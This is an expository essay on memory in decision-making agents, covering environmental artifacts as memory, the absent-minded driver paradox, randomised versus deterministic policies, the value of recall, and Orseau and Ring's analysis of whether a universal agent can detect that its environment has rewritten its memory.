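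In the corridor, if each step takes four bits to write down, D must be roughly 4L for the agent to use the sign. With a smaller D the agent earns 1/2 however many times it walks the corridor. With a larger D it can use the sign, but it may need a great deal of experience to learn how. The trees branch on the newest bits first, so if each square in between shows a random bit, they must branch on all of those bits before they reach the sign. Twenty such squares produce about a million contexts for each direction of the sign, and the agent has to learn what to do in each one separately. A controller with one stored bit avoids this problem by ignoring the random bits.

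### The environment as storage

The chalk marks are examples of what Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call artifacts in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. One observation is an artifact of another if seeing the first guarantees that the agent saw the second earlier. In their example, a reader folds down the corner of a page. When she later sees the folded corner, she knows she has seen the page unfolded. A chalked junction is an artifact of the left sign in the same way, as long as the agent always follows its marking rule.

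Their main theorem shows that if a history contains an artifact, one can delete the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees without losing any information about the next observation. The proof splits the full history's information about the next observation into the part that the shortened history contains and the part that the deleted observation adds. The added part is zero because the artifact already implies the deleted observation. If a history contains several artifacts that each guarantee a different earlier observation, one can delete all of those observations.

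The theorem applies only once the artifact is part of the history. The reader saves memory before that, between closing the book and seeing the fold again, because she expects the fold to be there. The definition of an artifact also excludes a mark that misleads once in a million times, though it would serve almost as well as a perfectly reliable one. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a more general theory would allow for uncertainty. Yet the junction in the corridor counts as an artifact of the plain squares before it, since nobody can reach it without having seen them, even though knowing that an agent has seen those squares doesn't help it choose a direction.

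To test whether artifacts can replace internal memory, Martin and colleagues trained simple learners to find a goal on a grid of 13 × 13 squares. Each square has its own faint pattern of random pixels, and the learner sees at most the 3 × 3 squares around it. Each time it reaches the goal, it receives a reward of 1 and returns to the start, so its total reward is the number of times it arrived. It acts on its current view alone, and its only memory is a set of weights, one for each combination of visible pixel and action, which it adjusts as it learns. The researchers varied the number of weights and what was visible on the floor. The table gives average total rewards over 30 runs.

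| Visible on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
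| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The learner's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, a learner with 16 weights reached the goal about as often as a learner with 400 weights did when no path was visible. The small learners are at a disadvantage partly because they see less, since 16 weights cover only 4 × 4 pixels, which is less than one square. Neural networks that saw the full view also benefited from a visible path, but less. A network of three layers with 16 units each averaged 4,313 with the shortest path and 3,658 without it. The researchers' measure of memory excludes the networks' replay buffer, which stores up to a million past experiences for them to learn from.

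The fading trail is the closest of these to the chalk marks, because the learner produces it by moving. The environment erases pixels at random, removing half of a trail in roughly 100 steps. Martin and colleagues say that a learner externalises memory if it matches a larger learner that lacks the artifact. Among the learners with a trail, only the one with 256 weights passed their statistical test. It beat the bare-floor learner with 400 weights by 7,599 arrivals to 6,434. But that larger learner had done worse than the bare-floor learner with 256 weights, probably by chance. The trail's advantage over the bare-floor learner of equal size is 757 arrivals, only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. The result for the landmarks has the same weakness.

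In a talk of the same title, Martin (2026) explains the reasoning behind the test. Achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or its environment. If an agent achieves the same goal with less of its own capacity, the environment must have supplied the rest. The weak point is the assumption that the amount is fixed, because a drawn path may make the task easier. If someone painted a correct arrow at the junction of the corridor, an agent with no memory would earn the full reward, but the arrow would record nothing that the agent had seen or done. The same is true of the researchers' fixed paths. Martin and colleagues note that the learners can read these paths but not write them, and infer that reading matters more than writing when learning to navigate. Alternatively, the fixed paths may be signposts, in which case only the trail tests whether the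 environment can serve as the agent's memory.

The trail appeared wherever the learners went, so they did not leave it on purpose. Martin lists it as an open question whether a learning agent can deliberately produce useful marks. Martin and colleagues mention two studies from the late 1990s in which an agent could act to set explicit memory states in its environment. The chalk in the corridor works the same way, except that the designer supplies the marking rule.

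## When does random choice beat every fixed rule?

An agent that remembers its complete history never gains by choosing at random. But random choice can help when an agent can't tell two of its decisions apart, because a deterministic policy makes it take the same action both times, even if the best plan needs one action first and a different one later.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this in advance.

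His memory state is the same at both junctions, so he can follow only two fixed rules, and neither takes him home. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1.

Now suppose he continues with probability p, making a new random choice at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

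The payoff peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3, where the slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero. Even a fair coin earns him 1.25, more than the best fixed rule.

He has to toss the coin at each junction, because the gain comes from tosses that can turn out differently at the two. If he tosses it once in the bar and obeys the result all night, he is following one of the two fixed rules, which earn 0 and 1, so he averages at most 1. He could do better still by drawing a slip at each junction from a bag that holds one marked "exit" and one marked "continue", without putting the first slip back. He would then get home half the time and earn 2 on average. But the bag would be serving as his memory, and Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids of this kind.

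### Should the driver change his mind at a junction?

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he has to carry it out. Suppose he has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and finds himself at a junction. He passes the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he believes with probability α = 3/5 that he is at the first. If he now adopts a new probability p for the rest of the trip, he expects

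α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The second bracket is his payoff if he is already at the second junction, where he gets 1 for continuing and 4 for exiting. The best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 3/5. Switching to it appears to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach a junction. If he follows the new rule at both junctions, his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1.

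The only plan the driver would keep after this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9 at each junction, which earns about 1.19 on average. If he can't randomize, he reverses whichever plan he made. If he planned to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing only 1. But if he planned to exit, he must be at the first junction, where exiting earns nothing, so he would rather continue.

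Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at a junction decides only what to do there, and should take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3. His two options are then

exit now: 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5

continue now: 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If he continues at the other junction with probability q, exiting is worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). These are equal only when q is 2/3, so no other random rule passes the test. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997), a companion note, adds that the best plan passes it in general.

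In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein, who invented the problem, accept this as one reasonable reading but not the only one. They ask why a driver who knows he will face identical circumstances again should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do later. The objection is fair, because someone who decides to exit at one junction would presumably reason the same way at another that looks the same.

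Despite the objection, the calculation that led him to switch is still flawed. The belief of 3/5 comes from counting junctions, so a trip that passes both junctions is counted twice, although it has only one payoff. This double counting is harmless if the driver is choosing a single turn, but it distorts the result if he is choosing a rule for several turns, as a commenter pointed out under Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver*. The table shows the result of each way of reasoning.

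| Turns the driver thinks he is deciding | Weight of a trip past both junctions | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one | Double | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This one and any later one | Double | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| All of them | Double | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| All of them | Single | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The first and last rows are the two consistent combinations that Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) build on in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The first uses causal decision theory, in which the agent judges an act by what that one act will bring about. The last uses evidential decision theory, in which the agent also treats the act as evidence of how it acts whenever it is in the same memory state. Under both, an agent following the best plan has no reason to depart from it. People also disagree about which of the two ways of counting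 is right in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a sleeper who forgets having been awake.

Wei Dai asks why the driver doesn't just remember or recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out. That seems sufficient for a driver who knows the whole problem, and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say that committing to the best plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour. The disagreement is about how a driver already on the trip can justify that rule. An agent with a poor policy can still use Aumann and colleagues' test to work out which way to adjust it. The value of an action at a single visit, multiplied by the average number of visits, is the rate at which the overall payoff changes as that action becomes slightly more likely at every visit.

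### Forgetting without absent-mindedness

In the driver's problem, unlike most cases of forgetting, the same memory state can occur twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness. Following a 1957 result by John Isbell, they prove that a single agent can gain from random choice only if it is absent-minded.

Suppose an agent's policy is fixed everywhere except in one memory state. If that state occurs at most once in any course of events, the expected payoff is an average of the payoffs for each action there, weighted by the action probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the agent can switch to the best single action without lowering the expected payoff. Repeating this for every memory state produces a deterministic policy at least as good as the original. The argument fails for the driver because his payoff contains p squared, and a function with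 a squared term can peak at a value of p between 0 and 1.

Random choice doesn't help in the corridor with a sign at the start. An agent that has forgotten the sign by the time it reaches the junction earns 1/2 on average whether it tosses a coin or always turns left. It makes only one choice, and randomness can't replace the information it has forgotten.

Randomness does not always help an absent-minded agent. If the payoff for reaching the motel were 5 instead of 1, the driver should always continue. But Piccione and Rubinstein show that for any problem with absent-mindedness, one can choose payoffs that make a random rule strictly better than every fixed rule. One way is to assign a payoff of 1 to a course of events in which the agent acts differently on two visits to the same memory state, and 0 to everything else. A random rule sometimes produces that course of events, which no fixed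 rule can do.

Repeated visits to the same decision can occur without a fault in anyone's memory. Tewolde and colleagues describe a content recommender installed on many people's phones, which are out of contact with the developer for a day. The system is meant to find out which content people like. Under a fixed rule it would show everyone the same item and learn very little, so each phone should choose at random. If we treat all the phones as a single agent, that agent has no record of what it has already done on other phones.

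The restriction to a single agent matters, since an agent with opponents may need to be unpredictable even if its memory is perfect.

### An environment that defeats every deterministic agent

The driver gains a third of a point by flipping a coin. Orseau and Ring describe an environment in which the gap between random choice and the best fixed rule is as large as possible. In their framework, whatever the environment outputs becomes the agent's entire memory for the next step. This environment has only two outputs: o₀, with no reward, and o₁, with a reward of 1.

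1. At step 1, the agent acts with an empty memory. The environment ignores the action and outputs o₀.
2. At step 2, the agent acts with o₀ in memory. The environment keeps its own record of this action, a₂, and outputs o₀ again.
3. At every later step, the environment compares the new action with a₂. If they match, it outputs o₀. If they differ, it outputs o₁.

A deterministic agent has one fixed action for the memory state o₀, and it takes this action at step 2. At step 3 its memory is again o₀, so it takes the same action, which matches a₂ and puts o₀ in its memory once more. This repeats at every later step, so the agent never receives a reward, and more computing power would not help.

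An agent that picks every action uniformly at random does much better. From step 3 on, each action differs from a₂ with probability 1 − 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions, so its average reward is the same. Orseau and Ring's paper gives 1/|A| instead, which seems to be a slip. The two expressions are equal when there are two actions, but with ten actions the average is 0.9, not 0.1. The correction strengthens the theorem, because the gap between the two agents approaches 1 rather than 0 as the number of actions grows.

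Orseau and Ring conclude that stochastic policies are "fundamentally necessary in certain universes (perhaps our own)". The theorem supports the first part of this claim, but it concerns only one environment. In a slightly different environment that rewards the agent for repeating a₂, an agent that always takes the same action collects every reward from step 3 on, while the uniformly random agent averages only 1/|A|. An agent that doesn't know which environment it faces has to weigh both possibilities.

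Orseau and Ring also require that no deterministic algorithm compute the agent's choices, which excludes the pseudo-random generators that computers normally use. Such a generator works from a stored number, which it updates with each use. If the environment overwrites that number along with everything else in memory, the generator gives the same result at every visit to o₀, so the agent is deterministic again.

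### A problem with no best policy

Orseau and Ring compare deterministic agents only with the uniformly random agent. A calculation that is not in their paper shows that an agent with two actions can get as close as desired to a perfect score but never reach it.

Call the actions 0 and 1. Let the agent choose 0 with probability p when its memory is o₀, and always choose 1 when its memory is o₁. With probability p, its action at step 2 is 0, and the environment will reward it for choosing 1. Sooner or later it does so from o₀, moves to o₁, and then chooses 1 forever, so its long-run average is 1. With probability 1 − p, its action at step 2 is 1, and the environment will reward it for choosing 0. It then needs 1/p steps on average to earn a reward, and wastes the following step by choosing 1. Its long-run average in this case is p/(1 + p). Overall it can expect

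p · 1 + (1 − p) · p/(1 + p) = 2p/(1 + p)

This is 2/3 for p = 0.5, about 0.95 for p = 0.9 and about 0.995 for p = 0.99. It approaches 1 as p approaches 1, but at p = 1 the agent is deterministic in o₀ and earns 0.

No other policy reaches a long-run average of 1 either. If the agent randomises its action in o₀, a₂ can take either value. To average 1, the agent would then have to always choose 1 in o₁ for one value of a₂ and always choose 0 for the other, but it can't tell which value occurred. Hellman and Cover's randomised learners likewise have no best version.

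No best policy exists under the long-run average because delay doesn't affect that average. With p close to 1, an agent whose action at step 2 was 0 waits a long time for its first reward, 1/(1 − p) steps on average, but the wait doesn't lower its long-run average. Universal agents give later steps less and less weight, so the wait lowers a policy's value and a best policy exists. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the best policy of the form above has p at about 0.88 and earns about 88 percent of the reward available from step 3 on.

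### What a reliable clock changes

If the agent has a clock that the environment can't alter, it no longer needs randomness here. It can choose 0 at step 2 and 1 at every later step, which earns a reward at every step from step 3 on. This deterministic policy outperforms every random policy that lacks a clock.

The clock works because it makes every memory state unique. The pair "o₀, step 3" differs from "o₀, step 2", so the agent is no longer absent-minded. It still has no record of what it did at step 2, but it can work that out from its policy and the time, unless it chose at random. One trusted bit that records whether step 2 is over would be enough in place of a full clock. Similarly, the driver would get home every time if he had a working odometer.

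The agent does badly because its memory holds only the latest output, and an agent that stored nothing would have the same problem without any tampering. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in 1994 that in partially observable decision problems, when policies depend only on the current observation, random ones can do arbitrarily better than deterministic ones. For example, a world might have two hidden states that look the same. In the first state, action A earns 1 and leads to the second. In the second state, action B earns 1 and leads back to the first. The wrong action loses 1 and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that always takes the same action earns at most one reward before it gets stuck and loses 1 at every step. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns 0 per step on average. An agent that knows where it starts and can remember its last action alternates between A and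 B and earns 1 at every step, so in this world the coin recovers only half of what the agent loses by lacking memory.

### How hard is it to find the best rule?

An absent-minded agent may be unable to work out what to do even if it knows its decision problem completely. Its expected payoff is a sum with one term for each course of events, and each term multiplies a payoff by the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. When a memory state recurs, its action probabilities appear as powers, as in the driver's 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, one can turn any polynomial into a decision problem whose expected payoff is that polynomial. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the possible probabilities.

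Finding the best policy for an agent that forgets is NP-hard, which means that a method guaranteed to solve it quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. It remains NP-hard in decision trees only three moves deep, even if the agent has a single memory state. The same is true without absent-mindedness, in trees of that depth with three actions per memory state. Ordinary forgetting is therefore enough to make planning difficult, although random choice is useful only with absent-mindedness. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that an agent that forgets nothing can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

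A less ambitious agent could look for a policy that passes Aumann and colleagues' test, meaning that no change at a single visit would improve it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these are exactly the policies that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum, so the agent can search for one by repeatedly adjusting its probabilities to raise its expected payoff. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, reports that a single agent can find such a policy in polynomial time if moderate precision is enough. No fast general method is known for very high precision.

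A bad policy can still pass the test. In an example from the 2023 paper, the agent can choose L, C or R, and its largest payoff, 5, requires L on the first visit to a memory state and R on the second. An agent that always chooses C earns nothing. Changing its action on only one visit would never earn the 5, so the policy passes. Choosing L and R with equal probability, together with the right action in a later memory state, earns 5/4 on average. The agent can find this improvement only by considering a change on both visits at once.

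When a forgetful agent faces an opponent, there may be no stable solution. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. The shot works only if both picks agree. If the shooter tosses a fair coin both times and the goalkeeper also picks a side at random, the shooter scores a quarter of the time. She could double this by always picking left. But a goalkeeper who expected that would always jump left, and the shooter would then do better to switch to always picking right. This game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies that are each a best reply to the other. Finite games where nobody forgets always have one. Once players can forget, even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be harder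 than NP.

Some kinds of forgetting are easier to deal with. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) concerns players who are not absent-minded. The largest class of such games previously known to be solvable in polynomial time was "A-loss recall", in which everything a player forgets can be traced to her forgetting her own actions. The paper presents a larger class that can also be solved in polynomial time. These games are of practical interest mostly because programs that play large games such as poker solve a smaller version in which the players deliberately forget unimportant details. Which details they forget affects how easy the smaller version is to solve.

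### What is recall worth?

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure how much an agent loses by forgetting. They divide the payoff the agent could get if it remembered everything it once knew or did by the payoff it can get with its actual memory. In one of their examples, an absent-minded agent in a game of chance can earn 2/3. With perfect recall it can earn 3/2, so the ratio, called the value of recall, is 2.25. The agent could earn 2 if it also saw how the chance event turned out, but the measure excludes this gain because the agent never had that information.

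The same ratio for some other problems shows how much it varies.

| Problem | Best payoff with actual memory | Best payoff with perfect recall | Value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, sign forgotten at the junction | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Absent-minded driver | 4/3 | 4 | 3 |
| Driver with three junctions, who gets 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise | 8/9 | 6 | 6.75 |

The value of recall has no upper limit. If the driver had to leave at the tenth of ten identical junctions and got nothing otherwise, his best random rule would be to continue with 90 percent probability at each junction. He would get home on about 4 percent of his trips, so perfect recall would multiply his expected payoff by about 26.

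For a single agent that plays as well as its memory allows, Berker and colleagues attribute all the loss from forgetting to two sources, absent-mindedness and chance events in the environment. In a problem with neither, forgetting causes no loss, because the best course of events passes through each memory state at most once and a fixed rule can assign each state the action needed there. Forgetting causes a loss in the corridor because chance sets the sign, and in the driver's problem because his memory state recurs. They also give a tight upper bound on the loss from each source and prove that the two bounds combine when both are present.

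Even with these bounds, deciding what an agent should remember is hard. Calculating the value of recall is NP-hard even for a single agent. Choosing which forgotten distinctions to restore when the agent has room for only some of them is also NP-hard, even if someone supplies the best policy for any choice on request.

An agent acting alone that plays optimally can't lose by remembering more, since it can ignore the extra information. But better memory can hurt an agent when others know about it. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice considers giving her money to an investment bot called Bobble, which starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it can run off with her money. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over does best to cooperate throughout, because if it tried to cheat, it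 would probably be caught during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. A Bobble with perfect recall would behave well in the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away, so Bobble's better memory leaves both worse off.

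## Can an agent tell that its memory has been altered?

The absent-minded driver knows before he sets out what he will forget, but Orseau and Ring consider an agent whose environment can rewrite its record of the past without warning. The agent believes this record, as people mostly believe their own memories. Orseau and Ring call this the counterfeit memory problem, and ask whether the agent could detect the changes if it had infinite computing power.

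### A memory that the environment writes

Each output of the environment becomes the agent's entire memory for the next step, as in the environment that defeats every deterministic agent. Here the output has the form of a history, a list of actions and observations. The agent calculates the value of each action from this visible history, using the same equation it would use with the true history. An ordinary environment is a special case that copies the old list at every step and adds the latest action and a new observation.

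Orseau and Ring call a visible history true if it meets two conditions, and counterfeit otherwise. At step t it must contain exactly t − 1 action-observation pairs, and every earlier memory state must be an opening segment of it, so entries never change once recorded. A history can meet both conditions even if the environment records the wrong action from the start and never changes it. In their first proof, Orseau and Ring treat such a history as counterfeit, so the definition also needs to require that each new entry contain the action the agent took. Observations have no equivalent condition because the agent sees nothing of the world except its memory, so an observation is whatever the environment first writes there.

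An agent has no earlier memory state to compare with its present one, so it can't directly check whether its memory has changed, but it can check its visible history for two other properties. The history is policy-consistent if every recorded action is the one the agent's policy would choose given the entries before it. It is watch-consistent if it is as long as the true history, and an agent with a reliable clock can check the length. All true histories have both properties, but some counterfeit histories have them too.

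### The self-consistency test

By Theorem 1, some visible histories are provably false. A history is false if it contains an action that the agent's policy would not have chosen given the entries before it. If the history were true, those entries would have been the agent's whole memory at the time, and the policy would have produced a different action.

The earlier three-step example shows when this works. The agent goes left at the first two steps, sees a 1 and then a 0, and goes right at step 3. Suppose the environment now changes the 1 to a 0. According to the record, the agent saw two 0s and went right. But an agent that has seen two 0s is certain that going left brings a reward, so it would have gone left. The agent can therefore tell that the record was changed. If the environment had made the same change one step earlier, the agent would have read "left, 0, left, 0", gone left, and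 found nothing wrong.

The test never raises a false alarm, but a contradiction doesn't reveal which entry is false. In the example, the altered entry could be either the observation or the final action.

Altered actions are easier to catch than altered observations. The test always catches an altered action if the earlier entries are unchanged, because the policy allows only one action at that point. It catches an altered observation only if that observation would have led the agent to act differently at some later point in the record. If each later action had an even chance of exposing the change, the test would miss it after ten actions about once in a thousand times. The test can't catch a change to the last observation, because no action follows it. An agent that always does the same thing, whatever it observes, can't catch any altered observation.

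To use the test, an agent needs a deterministic policy that it knows and that has never changed. An agent with infinite computing power can work out what it would have done at every past step, but a bounded agent would have to repeat all its past planning. If someone has upgraded the agent's program since then, true records may look false. Orseau and Ring mention the same problem for environments that can rewrite the agent's code. MC-AIXI-CTW, the practical approximation of AIXI, would also struggle because it plans by sampling possible futures, so it might choose differently if it faced the same decision again.

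AIXI does not perform this test, so a designer would have to add it. AIXI uses the recorded actions only as inputs to its candidate environments and does not check whether it would have chosen them.

### How an environment can erase half the past

By Theorem 2, an agent's record can remain policy-consistent even if the number of alterations to its memory grows in proportion to the number of steps it has lived through. The proof describes an environment that repeatedly lets the visible history grow normally for N steps, cuts off the latest N/2 entries, and changes the last observation that remains.

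In the first cycle with N = 10, the agent acts ten times and remembers ten entries. The environment then deletes entries 6 to 10 and changes the observation in entry 5. The agent reads the remaining five entries and continues from there. The table ignores the extra step that each cut may take.

| Real steps | Entries before the cut | Entries after the cut | Altered observations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
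| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| 100 | 55 | 50 | 10 |

After about 100 steps, the agent remembers about 50, and every fifth observation it remembers is false. Yet the agent really took every recorded action, and when it took each one, its memory held exactly the entries that precede that action in the record. The environment alters an observation only when no recorded action follows it. The agent then responds to the altered observation, so its later actions fit the record too, and the environment doesn't have to predict them.

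Cutting the record would count as an alteration even if the environment left the last observation unchanged, but the agent would then return to an earlier memory state and act as it did the first time. If the environment also changes the observation, it observes how the agent responds to both versions, while the agent remembers only one. A player who reloads a saved game to try a different line of dialogue has the same advantage over the game's characters. Orseau and Ring conclude that the environment can learn more about the agent than the agent can detect.

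The environment can remove any proportion of the agent's memory entries short of all of them. If it kept one entry in a hundred, the agent would have three or four days of memories after a year, all consistent with its policy. The theorem applies to every deterministic policy, however intelligent the agent.

### What a reliable clock rules out

An agent with a clock that the environment can't alter notices the first cut immediately, because it finds five entries where there should be ten. To deceive the agent, the environment has to fill the gap with invented entries. Each must include an action that the agent would have taken in a situation it never faced, so the environment has to predict the agent. This should be difficult, because an environment is a program and no program can compute what a universal agent does in general. Prediction becomes possible if the agent settles into a routine.

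Orseau and Ring reach different conclusions for different agents. They call a claim a "theorem" if they prove it and a "statement" if they only argue for it, since a proof would need more formal machinery.

| Agent | Reliable clock | Undetected alterations | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic agent | No | Unlimited | Proof (Theorem 2) |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Unlimited | Argument (Statement 1) |
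| Reinforcement-learning | Yes | Unlimited | Argument (Statement 2) |
| Knowledge-seeking | Yes | Finitely many | Argument (Statement 3) |

### Agents that settle into a routine

The argument about the prediction-seeking agent starts with two simple environments. One always shows 0 and the other always shows 1, whatever the agent does. In either, the agent soon predicts every observation correctly. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor using the universal prior makes at most K(x) errors on a deterministic binary sequence x. Once the agent stops making errors, it has no need to vary its actions, and Orseau and Ring expect it to follow a routine that a program could reproduce. Let T be a step by which the agent predicts correctly and follows such a routine in both environments.

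An environment's program can contain the agent's first T actions in each of the two worlds, along with its later routine in each, so it can write out either record at any length. Suppose the program shows the agent the record with 0s for T steps and then alternates between the two records forever. The agent then remembers a whole life of 0s at one step and a whole life of 1s at the next. Both records have the right length and contain the right actions. Such a program exists even if nobody knows T or could write it, because a program can contain any finite list.

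The argument has a gap, because the agent could predict perfectly and still act unpredictably. This could happen if it thought both actions almost certain to turn out as expected and chose between them by a tiny difference that no program can calculate. Its actions probably do become predictable, since it has better evidence about an action it has taken thousands of times than about one it has avoided, but Orseau and Ring don't prove this.

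For the reinforcement-learning agent, they rely on a claim from Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that in some environments the agent eventually stops exploring. They presume, again without proof, that it then follows a routine, and the rest of the argument is the same.

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the agent first deviates. The agent therefore expects very little reward from deviating, and because it never deviates, it never discovers that this expectation is wrong.

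Combining this with Orseau and Ring's construction gives a proof that neither paper contains. The proof uses the policy "always go left" and two environments that both give the full reward at every step, one showing a red light and the other a green one. As the agent learns, the reward it expects from going left approaches the maximum in both environments, so it never falls below some positive threshold, and one can build the prior for that threshold. The agent then goes left at every step of either history. An environment can switch the agent's memory between a red past and a green past at every step, and both versions always pass.

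This prior is artificial, so the proof doesn't show that AIXI is as easy to deceive under a more natural one. But there is no agreed natural prior. Leike and Hutter call the choice of the universal computer that defines the prior a big open question, and conclude that AIXI's optimality depends on that choice.

### Would more exploration help?

A designer could make a reward-seeking agent less predictable by having it explore forever. Orseau and Ring reply that the agent must still spend a growing share of its time collecting rewards, so in some environments it will follow a computable routine most of the time. They say the argument still holds if an environment can predict when the agent will follow that routine.

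An invented history may be hard to get right, because it has to contain the right exploratory actions at the right steps, and a single wrong action would show that it is false. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores whenever it could gain more than a certain amount of information, and it lowers this threshold over time. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the share of its steps spent exploring shrinks toward zero. But when it explores depends on the value of information under the universal prior. The paper shows only how to approximate this value ever more closely, not how to tell when the approximation is good enough. An environment could instead alter only observations from periods when the agent wouldn't have reacted to them, but it would have to identify those periods.

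If the agent explores at random, its policy is not deterministic, so finding an action in its record that it would rarely take no longer proves that the record is false.

### Why encryption is not enough

The agent might try to encrypt its history so that no environment could write a plausible false one. Orseau and Ring object that the agent doesn't write its own memory and can only send actions. If the environment always writes a 0 as the observation, no encrypted text reaches the agent's memory. Encryption could work only in environments where the agent's actions can influence what goes into memory.

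The agent could still use its actions as a code, for example by going left or right according to a secret rule. In effect, the self-consistency test already does this, with the policy as the secret rule. A special rule might be harder to guess, but the agent would sometimes have to give up a reward to follow it. If the rule is computable, some environment's program contains it, so deception remains possible. A secret can still make deception improbable under the prior, because including a random 128-bit key makes the program about 128 bits longer, which may leave that environment with very little weight.

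In the MIRI interview, Orseau said that obfuscation can only delay people who tamper with memory. Hibbard (2015) writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the position of an agent without any secure memory seems hopeless, and proposes a small protected store for authentication keys.

### Can a knowledge-seeking agent be deceived forever?

Orseau and Ring argue that a knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable. Suppose a program could predict all its actions in some environment q₁. One could then write a second environment, q₂, that behaves exactly like q₁ whenever the agent takes the predicted action and differently whenever it doesn't. If the agent always took the predicted action, it would never find out which of the two it was in. But the agent gains utility by ruling out environments, and one unpredicted action would tell it which of the two it was in. Ruling out q₂ would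 raise its utility by a fixed amount. Since the weights of all environments have a finite sum, the agent should eventually run out of experiments that offer more and take an action the program had not predicted.

Orseau and Ring then infer that no environment can keep supplying this agent with invented histories, because that would require predicting actions that no program can predict. So with a reliable clock, the agent can be wrong about its past only finitely often without the record containing evidence of the deception.

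Their version of the argument describes a difference between q₁ and q₂ at a single step. Missing one chance to see such a difference would not contradict a theorem about long-run learning, so q₂ has to offer the experiment repeatedly. The argument also needs the agent to learn what would happen if it took actions it doesn't take. The theorem in Orseau's 2011 paper shows instead that the agent's value approaches the best achievable, and only for a class of horizon functions. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that a revised agent does learn the consequences of untried actions, so the argument is better supported for that agent. But these theorems describe an agent with a true record of its past, and don't cover one whose past changes from one step to the next.

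A finite number of alterations can also be large. For any deterministic agent with two possible actions, a program can store what the agent would do in two rival histories of 1,000 steps each, which takes at most about 2,000 bits. An environment with this program can switch between the two histories at nearly every step until the stored actions run out. A longer list allows more switches, so for any given number of alterations, some environment makes more. Even a single undetected alteration can replace the agent's entire memory of its past.

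The most serious objection starts from Orseau and Ring's own caveat that an environment might not need to predict the agent if it could turn the true record into a false one that still fits the agent's policy. They consider swapping all the 0s and 1s, but reject this example because the agent's first action is always the same, so swapping it would expose the change.

That reply doesn't cover an environment that swaps only the observations. For some priors, this swap gives a counterexample, not in their paper, to Statement 3. Suppose the observations are 0 and 1, and the universal computer reads an extra bit at the start of each program that determines whether it prints the observations as they are or inverted. Every environment then has a mirror image with the same weight. A knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends only on the total weight of the environments that fit its record, which is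 the same for a record and its mirror image. The agent therefore gives each action the same value whichever of the two records it has in memory, and chooses the same action.

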